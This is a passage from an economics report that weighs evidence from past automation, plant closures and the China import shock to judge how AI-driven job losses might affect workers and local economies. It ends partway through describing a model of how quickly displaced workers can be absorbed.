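Edin and colleagues suggest that losses are larger at the bottom because more capable workers find it easier to switch out of a declining occupation, and so lose less. The workers most at risk would then be those already struggling in the occupation. The simplest economic model implies the opposite, that the best typists lose more than mediocre ones by becoming cashiers because they give up a rare talent.

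Dutch data show a similar gradual process inside firms. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studied firms that suddenly spent much more than usual on automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems or automated customer service. It compared people who had worked there for at least three years with similar people at firms that automated at least five years later. Over five years, the first group lost an average of 9 percent of one year's earnings.

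In a 2020 draft, Bessen and colleagues estimated the earnings loss at 10 percent and found that it came mainly from time out of work, with little sign of lower daily wages. Departures rose gradually, and by the fifth year 12.5 percent of the remaining long-serving workers were leaving annually, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. Recent hires lost no earnings on average. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the lost earnings, and more older workers retired early.

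Most of the workers in this average probably kept their jobs, so those who were displaced probably lost much more. Automation is also not always so gradual. *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms*, which uses a similar method, found that automation at multinational companies caused about 10 percent of existing workers to leave in the first year and 24 percent by the fourth. About a third of the workers in the comparison group had also left by the fourth year.

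Automation does more damage to workers when demand for labor is weak, according to three studies that used different methods and covered different countries and periods. Mei and Rindels found that workers displaced by technology during a recession fell further behind other displaced workers, with about three more weeks of unemployment and a 5 percentage point higher risk of leaving the labor force. Edin and colleagues found larger losses during Sweden's recessions. In the third study, the cities that failed to absorb would-be telephone operators were those hit hardest by the Depression.

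### How far these cases apply to AI

Each of these technologies took over a fairly narrow set of tasks. A mechanical switch could connect a local call, but it could not type a letter, take a doctor's notes or serve lunch, so young women could still take those jobs. The Swedish workers could leave declining occupations for others that were stable or growing. None of the studies covers a technology that also reduces demand in the occupations displaced workers would normally enter, as AI might.

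In Goldman's data, younger and better-educated workers recovered best, partly by moving into more analytical jobs, which earlier technologies had made more valuable. That route may be less dependable now because AI can do some analytical work. The displaced workers Braxton and Taska studied took lower-paid jobs where their old skills still had value. Workers in a similar position would lose more if AI reduced the value of those skills too.

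Past automation could also make AI's effects look worse than they will be. Dial switching was meant to replace operators, while much AI software helps people do their existing jobs. The Dutch researchers found that workers neither lost earnings nor left more often when their firms invested heavily in computers. If most employers use AI as they used computers, its effects on existing workers could be milder than those of past automation. In 2024, Feigenbaum and Gross also pointed out that cutovers were more abrupt than most of the automation expected then, so future workers should have more time to choose other careers. How much time they have will depend on how quickly AI improves and employers adopt it.

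## Plant closures and local economies

Job losses usually do more damage when they are concentrated in one place than when the same number is spread across a country. People who lose work compete for the same few openings, and local businesses lose customers. Economists disagree about how far the damage spreads. After very large layoffs in Germany, other local firms also cut jobs, but after smaller plant closures in Spain, some other local firms hired more people. Many workers recover by moving away, but the places they leave can stay depressed for decades.

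### The same 3,000 jobs, scattered or in one place

Suppose the United States loses 3,000 jobs, spread across the country in proportion to employment. At the pace of job growth in 2026, the economy would replace them in about a day. A commuting zone (a group of counties within which most residents both live and work) with 60,000 jobs would lose about one.

Now suppose all 3,000 jobs disappear in that zone because its largest employer closes. The zone loses 5 percent of its jobs, and replacing them takes nearly eight years if employment there then grows at the national rate. In both cases, the losses are less than 0.2 percent of a month's layoffs nationally.

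Even comparing the closure with the zone's own turnover can mislead. At national rates, the zone's employers would normally lay off about 600 people a month and hire about 2,000, so the closure equals five months of layoffs but only six weeks of hiring. The hiring comparison makes the closure sound manageable, but most of that hiring just moves people among the 57,000 jobs that remain. Unless employers add jobs or people retire or move away, about 3,000 more residents than before will be out of work at any time, even if they are not always the same people.

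### How the damage can spread

The closure first reduces local spending. If the 3,000 workers earned $50,000 each, the zone loses $150 million a year in pay, though savings and unemployment benefits initially limit the drop in spending. Restaurants, hairdressers and car repair shops sell mostly to residents, so they lose revenue and cut staff, who then spend less too.

The plant also stops buying from its suppliers. A toolmaker that sold half its output to the plant has to find other customers or shrink. Other firms in the industry can suffer even if they never did business with the plant, because nearby employers share a pool of trained workers and learn from each other's methods. Economists call these benefits agglomeration effects, and they weaken when a large employer closes.

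House prices tend to fall as well. *Regional Evolutions* (Blanchard and Katz, 1992) found that house prices respond strongly to changes in a state's employment. A family that owes $180,000 on a house now worth $160,000 needs $20,000 in cash to sell it and move. Cheaper housing also makes it easier to live on less, which gives people another reason to stay. *The Persistence of Local Joblessness* (Amior and Manning, 2017) notes that changes in housing wealth could in theory raise or lower migration, and concludes that these changes seem to matter little in practice. Falling prices may therefore trap some families without explaining why whole areas stay depressed.

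Lower property values, sales and incomes shrink the tax base, while the cost of maintaining roads and school buildings hardly changes, so the local government has to raise tax rates or cut services. Either choice can drive away more residents and employers, and cutting services also eliminates public jobs.

When a plant closes, many people with similar skills look for work at once. A machinist who loses a job in an ordinary month might compete with a handful of others for the next opening, but after a closure there could be hundreds. Some will wait a long time for a new job, and long waits usually go with large earnings losses. However, the remaining employers can hire experienced workers who may accept lower pay. If those employers expand, they can offset part of the loss.

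### Large layoffs in West Germany

Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, used social security records to study 62 mass layoffs in West Germany between 1981 and 2004. Each layoff was at a plant in the tradable sector, which sells to national or world markets, and eliminated at least 500 jobs for at least two years. The average layoff cut about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9 percent of employment in the district. The plants were leading local employers and paid 27 percent more than the average plant nearby.

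Most of the layoffs happened in recessions and declining industries, so the districts would probably have lost some jobs anyway. To allow for this, the researchers paired each district with another that had a similar mix of industries, ages and skills. Employment grew at about the same rate in both groups during the four years before the layoffs.

Four years after a layoff, the affected district had lost 3.7 percent of its jobs relative to its matched district, nearly twice the initial cut. After ten years the gap was 6.5 percent. Other firms accounted for about 35 percent of the loss after four years and 55 percent after ten. They started cutting jobs a year after the layoff, so a shock that hit every local firm at once is unlikely to explain the losses.

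If the zone in the example followed the same pattern, its loss would grow from 3,000 jobs to about 5,800 after four years and 10,000 after ten. This estimate is rough, because losing 5 percent of local jobs at once is a much bigger shock than the German average.

Firms in the same broad industry as the plant lost 5 percent of their jobs within four years, compared with 2.4 percent at other tradable firms and 1.4 percent in the non-tradable sector, which serves mainly local customers. But the non-tradable sector employed more than half of local workers, so its losses still came to about 0.4 jobs for every job cut in the original layoff.

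The pattern suggests that agglomeration effects did more damage than lost local spending. Lost suppliers do not seem to have been the main channel, since industries that traded heavily with the plant's industry did not lose more jobs than others. Using a model rather than direct measures of productivity, Gathmann and colleagues calculate that a 1 percent fall in local tradable employment reduces the productivity of those firms by 0.22 percent.

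Wages in the affected districts showed little sign of a lasting fall, perhaps because collective agreements prevented cuts. The remaining employers therefore had little chance to hire people at lower pay.

### Smaller closures in Spain

In *Big plant closures and local employment*, Jofre-Monseny, Sánchez-Vidal and Viladecans-Marsal found a much milder outcome. They studied 45 factories whose owners moved production out of Spain between 2001 and 2006, mostly to China or Eastern Europe. The median closure eliminated 264 jobs. They compared each factory's municipality and its neighbors within ten kilometers with up to four areas that had similar employment, both in total and in the affected industry.

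By 2008, the local industry had lost only 0.6 to 0.7 jobs for every job at the closed plant. Existing firms in the industry had added about 0.2 jobs for each one lost, and new firms about 0.1. The closures had no detectable effect on local services, other manufacturing industries, population or unemployment. The main estimate is too imprecise to rule out a one-for-one loss, but in a separate database of firms, the plants' local rivals also added jobs. At the Spanish rate, the zone in the example would end up with about 2,000 fewer jobs, roughly a third of the four-year loss that the German results imply.

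The share of local jobs lost was larger in Spain, at about 3 percent, so it cannot explain the difference. The state of the economy is a more likely explanation, since Spain grew by 3.1 percent a year over the period, while many of the German layoffs came around the 1993 recession. The Spanish plants were also much smaller, and on average they had provided only about 30 percent of local jobs in their industry, so other employers nearby could hire people with the right skills. Regional governments often helped the laid-off workers find jobs.

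National differences probably matter less. Vom Berge and Schmillen's *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment* (2023) found that German municipalities also absorbed about a quarter of the job losses within a year. Gathmann and colleagues note that an earlier version of that paper covered much smaller layoffs than their own study did.

Research from other countries is closer to the bleaker German result. Laws found in *Localised employment spillovers* that mass layoffs in the United Kingdom led nearby firms to cut jobs for at least five years, an effect that halved with about every kilometer of distance. *Cultural and public services as factors of city resilience?* found that after large plants in Canada closed or shrank, other local industries had sizable job losses and the population grew more slowly.

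Local economies can evidently absorb some plant closures fairly well. The reassuring view of AI job losses is most plausible for places like the Spanish ones, where the economy is growing and other employers want the same skills.

### Whether people move to where the jobs are

Economists have often expected migration to repair much of the damage. Blanchard and Katz examined how US states adjusted to changes in employment between 1950 and 1990. After a bad shock, a state's unemployment rate rose relative to the national rate but returned to normal within five to seven years because workers left. The jobs did not come back, and a typical loss of 1,000 grew to about 1,700 after four years before settling at about 1,500.

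Suppose the zone in the example had 80,000 working-age residents, and 60,000 of them, or 75 percent, had jobs. With 57,000 jobs left, the employment rate would fall to about 71 percent, and it would return to 75 percent if 4,000 of those residents moved away. If they left within a few years, the closure would permanently shrink the zone, but the people who stayed would be short of work only temporarily.

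Later evidence points to a slower recovery. Amior and Manning used census data going back to 1950 for 722 commuting zones and found that population changes over a decade close only about 40 percent of a gap in the local employment rate. Employment also responds, partly because jobs disappear when people leave, so they predict that 68 percent of the gap would remain after ten years. In the example, the employment rate would still be about 2.6 percentage points too low after a decade and 1.7 points too low after two. That would count as lasting harm to a place under the ten-year threshold used here.

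Even such slow adjustment cannot explain how long local joblessness has lasted. Among the 50 largest commuting zones, a 10-point difference in employment rates in 1980 was typically still a 5-point difference in 2010. Climate and the makeup of the population explained little of this. Amior and Manning argue that the differences last because bad shocks tend to repeat. A region that falls behind in one decade usually falls further behind in the next, so people keep leaving, but not fast enough to match the loss of jobs. A town that suffers one closure could therefore recover sooner than one whose main industry declines for 30 years.

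The Great Recession also did lasting damage to employment. *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (Yagan, 2019) used administrative records to follow people over time. For each additional percentage point that unemployment rose in an area between 2007 and 2009, working-age people from that area were over 0.3 points less likely to be employed in 2015, six years after the recession ended. This effect accounts for more than half of the fall in the age-adjusted national employment rate between 2007 and 2015.

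Blanchard and Katz may have found faster recovery partly because they studied an earlier period. Amior and Manning report mixed evidence that population now responds less to local job losses than it used to. They also found that graduates and people of prime working age move more readily in response to shocks than non-graduates and older people.

Gathmann and colleagues found a similar age gap when they followed workers instead of districts. Four years after a layoff, people who had been working in the district were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a job than people from the matched district. Some had found jobs elsewhere, and fewer outsiders had moved in to compete with those who stayed. Workers under 50 had no loss of employment on average, but those over 50, who seldom moved, were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed.

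Those averages cover everyone who worked in the district. The laid-off workers were almost 40 percentage points less likely to be employed four years later, although some had retired early or become self-employed, which the records do not cover. Those who found jobs had lasting wage losses of about 8 percent. Since the laid-off workers made up about 2 percent of the local workforce, their job losses alone could produce nearly all of the 0.8-point average. Most other workers in the district apparently kept their jobs or found new ones, even as the district declined.

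### Overdose deaths after car plants closed

Plant closures may also damage health. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) covers 112 US counties where manufacturing made up a large share of jobs. A car assembly plant closed in or near 29 of them between 2002 and 2009. The other 83 were in commuting zones where every car assembly plant stayed open.

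Before the closures, opioid overdoses killed about 1 in 100,000 adults aged 18 to 65 each year in both groups of counties. Five years after a closure, the annual death rate had risen by 8.6 per 100,000 more in the affected counties than in the others, where the rate was about 12 per 100,000. The margin of error for the 8.6 estimate runs from 2.6 to 14.6.

The increase was largest among non-Hispanic white men aged 18 to 34, at 20.1 per 100,000. These men were between 13 and 29 when the plant closed, so many had probably never worked there. They may have suffered from losing jobs they could have expected to get, but death certificates did not give occupations and the study could not test this.

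Overdose deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before the closures, and the estimated effect was much smaller and not statistically significant in counties with less manufacturing. But only ten commuting zones had closures, and another change, such as a new supply of heroin, could have happened at the same time. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* describes several studies as relatively strong evidence that losing work opportunities contributes to overdose deaths. The size of the effect probably depends on which drugs are available, so a future closure could cause far fewer deaths, or more.

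### What a concentrated AI shock could look like

Suppose the 3,000 jobs in the example are in call centers and insurance back offices, and AI systems come to handle most of the calls and claims. The companies that save money are based in other cities and serve customers across the country, so most of the gains go elsewhere while the losses stay in the zone.

The offices might shrink without announcing any layoffs, by not replacing people who leave. If 30 percent of the staff left each year, fewer than 1,500 of the 3,000 jobs would remain after two years. That would be easier on the employees than a sudden closure, but the zone would still lose the spending and tax revenue, and young people looking for a first office job would find fewer openings.

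In some ways this could be worse than a factory closure. The Spanish towns recovered partly because other firms in the industry hired more people, which is unlikely if every call center in the zone adopts the same technology. The German estimates may also understate the damage from such a shock, because they compare districts with similar industries and so leave out losses that the whole industry shares. Moving would help laid-off workers less if demand for call center workers fell everywhere. And if AI took over call handling first, then claims processing, then bookkeeping, the zone could face repeated shocks like those that Amior and Manning blame for lasting joblessness.

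Other differences would make the damage milder. Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2025) found in *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing and Structural Change* that workers lose considerably less pay after losing service jobs than manufacturing jobs, because manufacturers had paid larger wage premiums. Office workers may also have skills that more kinds of employers can use. When dial telephones replaced operators, the next generation of young women found other work in most cities, although the operators themselves often did worse. Many young people in a town with a growing hospital or university could do the same, especially if the offices shrank over a decade instead of two years. A 58-year-old claims processor who owns a house there and does not want to move would have fewer options.

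## Import competition from China and its likeness to AI

The rapid rise of Chinese imports from the 1990s onward eliminated one to two million US jobs in exposed industries and places, an episode economists call the China shock. These were a tiny share of all the jobs that ended in those years, yet the hardest-hit places still had lower employment rates in 2019. AI's effects will probably be spread much more evenly across the country. But workers who recovered from the China shock usually did so by moving to parts of the economy it had not affected, and AI may leave fewer of those.

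### The churn comparison in 2004

Economists once compared job losses from trade with ordinary turnover, much as people now do with losses from AI. In *Trade and Jobs* (2004), a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Ben Bernanke cited Lori Kletzer's estimate that imports had eliminated about 310,000 American jobs a year between 1979 and 1999. About 31 million jobs ended each year, and Bernanke halved that number to exclude seasonal and temporary layoffs. Imports therefore accounted for slightly more than 2 percent of lasting job losses. *Trade, Jobs, and the Economic Outlook for 2005* (Plosser, 2005) put the share due to offshoring at 1 percent.

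Bernanke was more careful than many people who make this comparison about AI. Besides excluding temporary layoffs, he said that trade losses could "loom large in specific industries and geographic areas", and mentioned North Carolina's textile and furniture workers. He also noted that people displaced from industries with heavy import competition lost about 13 percent of their earnings on average, more than those displaced from less exposed ones. He wanted the government to help displaced workers retrain and find new jobs.

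But the 2 percent figure came from a period that ended before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Bernanke argued that imports could not explain the weak job market of the early 2000s either, because total imports had fallen as a share of the economy since 2000. That total hid a rise in imports from China, from $122 billion in 2000 to $330 billion in 2007, after adjusting for inflation.

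Better data on China would have made the ratio look even more reassuring. By a cautious estimate published in 2013, Chinese competition eliminated 982,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or about 140,000 a year. That is less than 1 percent of Bernanke's 15 million. Employers now attribute about 16,000 job cuts a month to AI, or roughly 190,000 a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a net loss of jobs and the second counts announced layoffs in a larger workforce. Still, the China case shows that a shock can do lasting damage even when its job losses look negligible beside normal churn.

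### Measuring how exposed each place was

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013), the best-known study of the damage, compares 722 commuting zones, which cover the mainland United States, from 1990 to 2007. Some zones made furniture, toys or clothing, which China began to export in huge quantities, while others made products that faced little Chinese competition.

The study measures a zone's exposure as the growth in Chinese imports per local worker:

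Exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

Lᵢⱼ is the number of people in zone i who work in industry j, Lⱼ is the industry's national workforce, and Lᵢ is the zone's total employment. ΔMⱼ is the rise in US imports from China in that industry. If imports of Chinese furniture rise by $6 billion, a zone with 2 percent of the country's furniture workers is assigned 2 percent of the increase, or $120 million. If the zone has 60,000 workers in total, that is $2,000 per worker. The zone's total exposure is the sum of these per-worker amounts across all industries.

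Imports can also rise because Americans want to buy more. In a housing boom, stores sell more furniture from both China and North Carolina, so imports and local jobs increase together. Simply comparing imports with local jobs would then understate the harm from Chinese competition.

Autor and colleagues addressed this with an instrumental variable, a second measure used to isolate the part of import growth that came from changes in China. In place of US imports, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If all these countries started buying much more Chinese furniture at the same time, the most likely reason is that Chinese factories had become better or cheaper. They also used each zone's mix of industries from ten years earlier, in case employers had already adjusted to the competition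 they expected.

The method could still fail if demand changed in the same way in all rich countries, as it might have during the housing booms many of them had in the 2000s. But the results barely changed when steel, glass and cement were left out, or when clothing, footwear and textiles were. The zones that later faced the most Chinese competition had not been losing manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s, so the results probably don't just reflect an older decline.

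### Lost jobs and lower employment

Each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Other local employers did not make up for the loss. The overall employment rate fell by about 0.8 points, and average weekly earnings fell by about 0.8 percent.

If the zone in the furniture example has 80,000 working-age residents, $2,000 of imports per worker would leave it with about 950 fewer manufacturing workers and about 1,240 fewer employed people overall. About 350 of the 1,240 would be looking for a job, and the other 890 would have left the labor force, so the unemployment rate would not reflect most of the lost employment. About one in ten of the people who lost work ended up on federal disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. Spending on disability benefits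 rose more than thirty times as much as spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal program for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

The study found no clear sign that people moved away, although its estimates are too imprecise to rule out some migration. A later review, *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), concluded that wages and labor force participation in exposed areas stayed low, and unemployment stayed high, for at least a decade after the shock began.

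The harm also lasted after the shock stopped growing. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that import competition leveled off in 2010, but the more exposed zones still had lower employment rates and income per person in 2019. Those nine years are close to this report's ten-year threshold for lasting harm to a place.

### Why high earners recovered

Research on places cannot show what happened to individual workers. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) used Social Security records from 1992 to 2007 to follow more than 500,000 people with steady jobs. It classified them by their 1991 industry, even if they later left it, and compared manufacturing workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with similar workers in one at the 25th.

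Over the 16 years, workers in the more exposed industry earned less, with a total shortfall of 46 percent of one year's pay. This is much smaller than the typical loss after a mass layoff, but it is an average that includes people who never lost their jobs. Disability benefits replaced only about 5 percent of the lost income.

Losses differed greatly by pay level. They were about 1.2 years' pay among the lowest-paid third of workers, about half that in the middle third, and essentially zero in the top third. Workers in all three groups lost similar amounts of income from their original employer. High earners made up for it by finding work outside the affected sector, while low earners often moved to other manufacturers that were also competing with China.

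These repeated moves made the harm worse. In 2007, workers' exposure at their current employer was still strongly correlated (0.43) with their exposure in 1991. The correlation would have been only 0.17 if everyone who left their first employer had also left manufacturing. The most exposed workers also changed jobs more often than others, so some of the damage from Chinese imports would have looked like a healthy, flexible labor market in counts of separations and hires.

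Workers who had been with their employer for less than five years lost far more than those with longer tenure. This qualifies the research on mass layoffs, much of which covers only people with several years in their jobs. If AI mostly displaces people early in their careers, their short tenure would not necessarily protect them.

### Places that recovered with different workers

Places exposed to Chinese imports eventually gained jobs, but most went to people other than the original workers. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked employment, census and tax records to follow places and workers from 2000 to 2019. The estimates below compare a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average with an average zone.

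By 2010, the more exposed zone had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 0.8 percent of its initial working-age population and had gained back only about 60 percent of that number in other sectors. By 2019, the manufacturing loss had grown to 1.4 percent, but the gain in other sectors had reached 3.5 percent. In a zone with 80,000 working-age residents, that would be about 1,100 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2,800 more jobs in other sectors.

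The number of jobs did recover, but the zone's employment rate was still about one percentage point lower in 2019. Its working-age population had grown faster, so there were more people for the available jobs. Some of that growth may have had other causes, since controlling for earlier population trends reduced the estimated effect on population from about 5 percent to 3 percent.

More than half of the job gains were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in stores, restaurants and hotels. These industries tend to pay similar workers less than manufacturing does. Many of the jobs went to people who had been too young to work in 2000, or to immigrants taking their first American job. Women filled about three-quarters of the additional jobs. The number of jobs outside manufacturing grew by roughly ten times the number of additional manufacturing workers who moved into them.

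By 2010, people who had worked in manufacturing in the more exposed zone in 2000 were almost one percentage point less likely to have a job than similar workers in an average zone. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, so the lasting harm was mainly to the quality of their jobs. Those who had started with low or mid-level pay were less likely to have moved into well-paid work. Contrary to what economists had expected, workers from exposed zones were also less likely to have taken a job in another zone.

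Even this shock worked largely through reduced hiring. Factory closures put many people out of work, but Autor and colleagues found that over the full 19 years, manufacturing shrank mainly because fewer young people entered it, especially white men without degrees. Some of that was inevitable over such a long period, since many of the original workers would have retired anyway. But a count of layoffs attributed to China would have missed much of the decline.

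Places do not always regain even the number of jobs they lost. The economists Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak found that the Brazilian regions hit hardest by cuts in import tariffs fell further behind over time. Autor and colleagues cite this work as evidence that losing some employers can make a place less productive for others, which adds to the initial damage.

### Cheaper goods and the disputed national total

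Critics of the China shock research argue that it emphasizes losses and leaves out most of the gains. The research compares zones, so it can only measure differences between them. Suppose Chinese competition eliminates 3 percent of the jobs in an exposed zone, while cheaper goods and parts raise employment by 1 percent everywhere. The exposed zone ends up with 2 percent fewer jobs and an unexposed zone with 1 percent more. The study would correctly find a gap of 3 points, but a national total calculated from that gap would leave out the gain that both zones shared.

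Manufacturers that buy Chinese parts are one possible source of such gains. In Japan, areas specialized in industries with large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs, because local firms could buy cheaper parts and export more. The US studies reviewed in *Places versus people*, however, found no clear gain or loss in employment in industries that bought from the affected sectors, and job losses in industries that sold to them.

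Lower prices benefited consumers all over the country, but the job losses were local. Even with generous estimates of the gains to consumers, average real incomes seem to have fallen in a substantial share of commuting zones.

Estimates of the national total vary widely. Applying the 2013 results to all the growth in Chinese imports implies that they caused 44 percent of the fall in the share of Americans working in manufacturing between 1990 and 2007. Autor and colleagues preferred a figure of 21 percent, or 1.53 million jobs, which counts only the import growth that came from changes in China. Their 2021 study implies 55 percent for 2000 to 2019. The periods and methods differ, and all three figures assume that jobs lost in exposed zones did not reappear elsewhere. The evidence that exposed places fell behind others is much stronger than the evidence for any national total.

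### The case that AI will be different

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, makes the most detailed argument that AI will not repeat the China shock. It compared the 5 percent of workers most exposed to Chinese imports with several groups exposed to AI. The broadest of these groups includes all workers with at least half of their tasks exposed.

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
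|---|---|---|
| Share of US workers | 5% | 27% |
| High school diploma or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Among the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |

The differences are larger under a stricter definition of AI exposure. Nearly two-thirds of workers with at least 90 percent of their tasks exposed are in the top third of earners, though this group makes up less than 1 percent of the workforce. EIG points out that high earners lost almost nothing from the China shock, and that better-educated workers also did better after the Great Recession and the decline of coal.

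Exposure to AI is spread more evenly across places than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, and the next forty had 3.2 times the average. The ten zones most exposed to AI have 1.2 times the average. Those ten zones also have unusually many college graduates, and well-educated places have tended to recover faster from economic shocks, partly because they attract new residents and more businesses start there.

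This is a strong argument against expecting AI to produce a new Rust Belt. If AI reduces employment by a similar amount almost everywhere, few places will lose a large share of their jobs while the rest of the country prospers, so local declines like those described in the previous section should be rarer.

### Whether education will protect workers again

EIG's argument about education is weaker, because it depends on why educated workers did well before. The 2013 study found that competition from China reduced manufacturing employment by nearly the same number of percentage points among people who had attended college and people who had not. The two groups differed outside manufacturing, where local employment fell clearly for people without any college but, if anything, rose slightly for those who had attended.

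The 2014 study supports the same explanation, since high earners recovered by leaving the affected sector. By EIG's count, 82 percent of Americans worked in industries with no measured exposure to Chinese imports, so an accountant at a toy factory could move to a hospital or a bank. Moving would help much less if AI did the accounting there too.

Educated workers would still have some advantages, since they tend to have more savings, many can learn a new occupation quickly, and AI could raise demand for some of their skills. But past recoveries from import competition are weak evidence about recovery from AI, because AI can do educated work, and the jobs that made those recoveries possible may be exposed too.

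The AI-exposed group also includes many people who are not highly educated. If 27 percent of about 160 million workers are exposed, the group has about 43 million people. About 7 million of them, or 17 percent, have a high school diploma or less, which is more than the roughly 6 million workers of all education levels in EIG's China group. Their better-educated colleagues raise the group's average education, but that higher average doesn't help a claims clerk find another job.

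### What an even map can hide

The figure of 1.2 times the average measures how evenly exposure is spread, not how high it is. Suppose EIG's ratios also apply to the share of workers in the exposed groups. In the ten zones most exposed to China, about 29 percent of workers would have been highly exposed (5.8 times 5 percent). In the ten most exposed to AI, about 32 percent would be (1.2 times 27 percent). This calculation is rough because the ratios come from average exposure and the two kinds of exposure are not equivalent. But it shows that AI could in principle affect as large a share of workers in its most exposed zones as Chinese imports did in theirs, even though exposure to AI is spread far more evenly.

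The map could also depend on which tasks employers automate first. EIG's measure gives equal weight to an hour saved in a call center and an hour saved in a law office. If companies automate call centers years before law offices, the early job losses will fall mostly in places with many call centers, and some of those places may have only average exposure overall.

The underlying scores are also dated. Human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4, released in 2023, produced them by judging which tasks AI could speed up. Their judgments mostly agreed, and the reviewers tried to allow for software that developers might build on the models. But AI has improved greatly since then, and newer systems can complete long tasks that the early models could only assist with. Updated scores would probably show more exposed workers. They might also show exposure spread even more evenly, which would strengthen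 EIG's argument about geography and weaken its argument that the shock will be mild.

### Speed, scale and monetary policy

EIG accepts that its conclusion could be wrong if AI displaces workers much faster than trade did, or many more of them. Installing an AI agent could take far less time than moving a factory to China. EIG considers a rapid, very large shock unlikely, mainly because companies need to build data centers first and the price of computing equipment has been rising at its fastest pace since 1959. These limits make the worst case less likely, but they don't show that a smaller shock would do little harm.

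Even in a moderate case, AI could eliminate many jobs. About 6 million workers were highly exposed to Chinese imports, and estimates of the jobs lost run from 1 to 2 million, or a sixth to a third of that number. At the same rate, AI would eliminate 7 to 14 million jobs among the 43 million people in EIG's broadest group. Nobody knows whether the rates will be similar. Speeding up half of a worker's tasks with AI is very different from selling a rival product at half the price, and it may lead an employer to hire more people. But EIG's conclusion depends heavily on AI exposure leading to job loss less often than import exposure did.

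Early data can also mislead. The 2014 study found that only about a quarter of the growth in import competition between 1991 and 2007 came before 1999. Someone who judged the shock in 1999 would have missed most of it despite having eight years of data, and ChatGPT has been available for only four.

EIG's last argument is that monetary policy could do more about widespread job losses from AI than it could about local losses from Chinese imports. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could do little for a few struggling furniture towns while demand elsewhere was strong. Lower rates would help more if AI caused unemployment everywhere. This is a good point, because displaced workers usually do much better when employers are hiring, and the Federal Reserve can encourage hiring by making it cheaper to borrow.

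But lower interest rates cannot restore demand for a particular skill. If an accounting firm attracts more clients and serves them with more software, displaced accountants gain little. Bernanke also relied on monetary policy in 2004 to help create jobs for people displaced by trade. National unemployment stayed fairly low until the financial crisis, yet places exposed to Chinese imports and lower-paid workers continued to fall behind. The Federal Reserve could more easily offset an evenly spread shock, though many displaced workers could still end up in worse jobs.

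### David Autor's view of AI

David Autor, whose research did most to document the China shock, says in Rogelberg's Fortune article *‘The gains will be substantial’* (2026) that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". Chinese competition only hurt American manufacturers, because rivals were suddenly charging much less, whereas AI will raise productivity at many of the firms that use it. Autor also expects AI to affect particular job functions across the economy rather than particular industries and regions.

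He still expects AI to displace workers, and thinks the overall changes to work could be larger than those from trade, though without wiping out any one profession. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is more optimistic. Rogelberg reports that Slok expects AI to follow much the same pattern as the China shock, which he considers good news because cheap Chinese parts helped many American businesses grow. Slok expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. That could be true nationally and still leave many people worse off, as happened in the zones where most of the new jobs went to newcomers.

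Autor's distinction between firms and workers seems more useful than either parallel. A company that becomes more productive with AI can stay open, pay local taxes and buy from local suppliers, while a bankrupt furniture factory cannot. AI should therefore do less harm to local economies than Chinese imports did. But a company's survival offers less protection to a worker whose main function AI has taken over.

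## Models of how fast displaced workers can be absorbed

An economy can absorb only a limited number of displaced workers at a time. When occupations shrank slowly in the past, many workers had time to retire or move. If the same number of jobs disappears quickly, far more people compete at once for the same openings and training places, and some give up. Three recent models examine different bottlenecks. They help show when a given number of job losses would do more harm, but they cannot forecast the effects of AI because nobody has measured how many displaced workers the economy can absorb in a year.

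### The same job losses on two schedules

In the November 2026 version of *Too Fast to Adjust*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati holds the final amount of automation fixed and changes only how quickly firms adopt the technology. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as more firms copy the early adopters, and slows again when few firms are left:

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

Here a is the share of eventual adoption that has already happened, and κ sets the speed. If AI eventually takes over a share ī of all work, the flow of newly displaced workers per year, as a share of the workforce, is

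Φ = īκa(1 − a)

Displacement peaks at īκ/4 when adoption is half complete, because the product a(1 − a) is largest at a = 1/2. Doubling the adoption speed doubles the peak but leaves total displacement unchanged, because the displacement lasts half as long.

Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 percent of work and that firms start with a tenth of this adoption complete. The table applies the main results to a workforce of 160 million.

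| | Slower path (κ = 0.3) | Faster path (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Total workers displaced | 50 million | 50 million |
| Annual displacement at the peak | 4.2 million | 14 million |
| Displaced workers who persistently leave the labor force | 4 million (8%) | 13 million (26%) |

Under these assumptions, speed alone would push another nine million people out of the labor force. But the scenario is extreme, with more than three times the 15 million displaced workers in Goldman Sachs's newer forecast.

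### How a queue slows everyone in it

After losing their jobs, workers in the model enter a period of adjustment, which includes job search, retraining and earning credentials. This takes instructors, counselors and training places, and nobody can add those instantly. The number of workers who successfully complete adjustment each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

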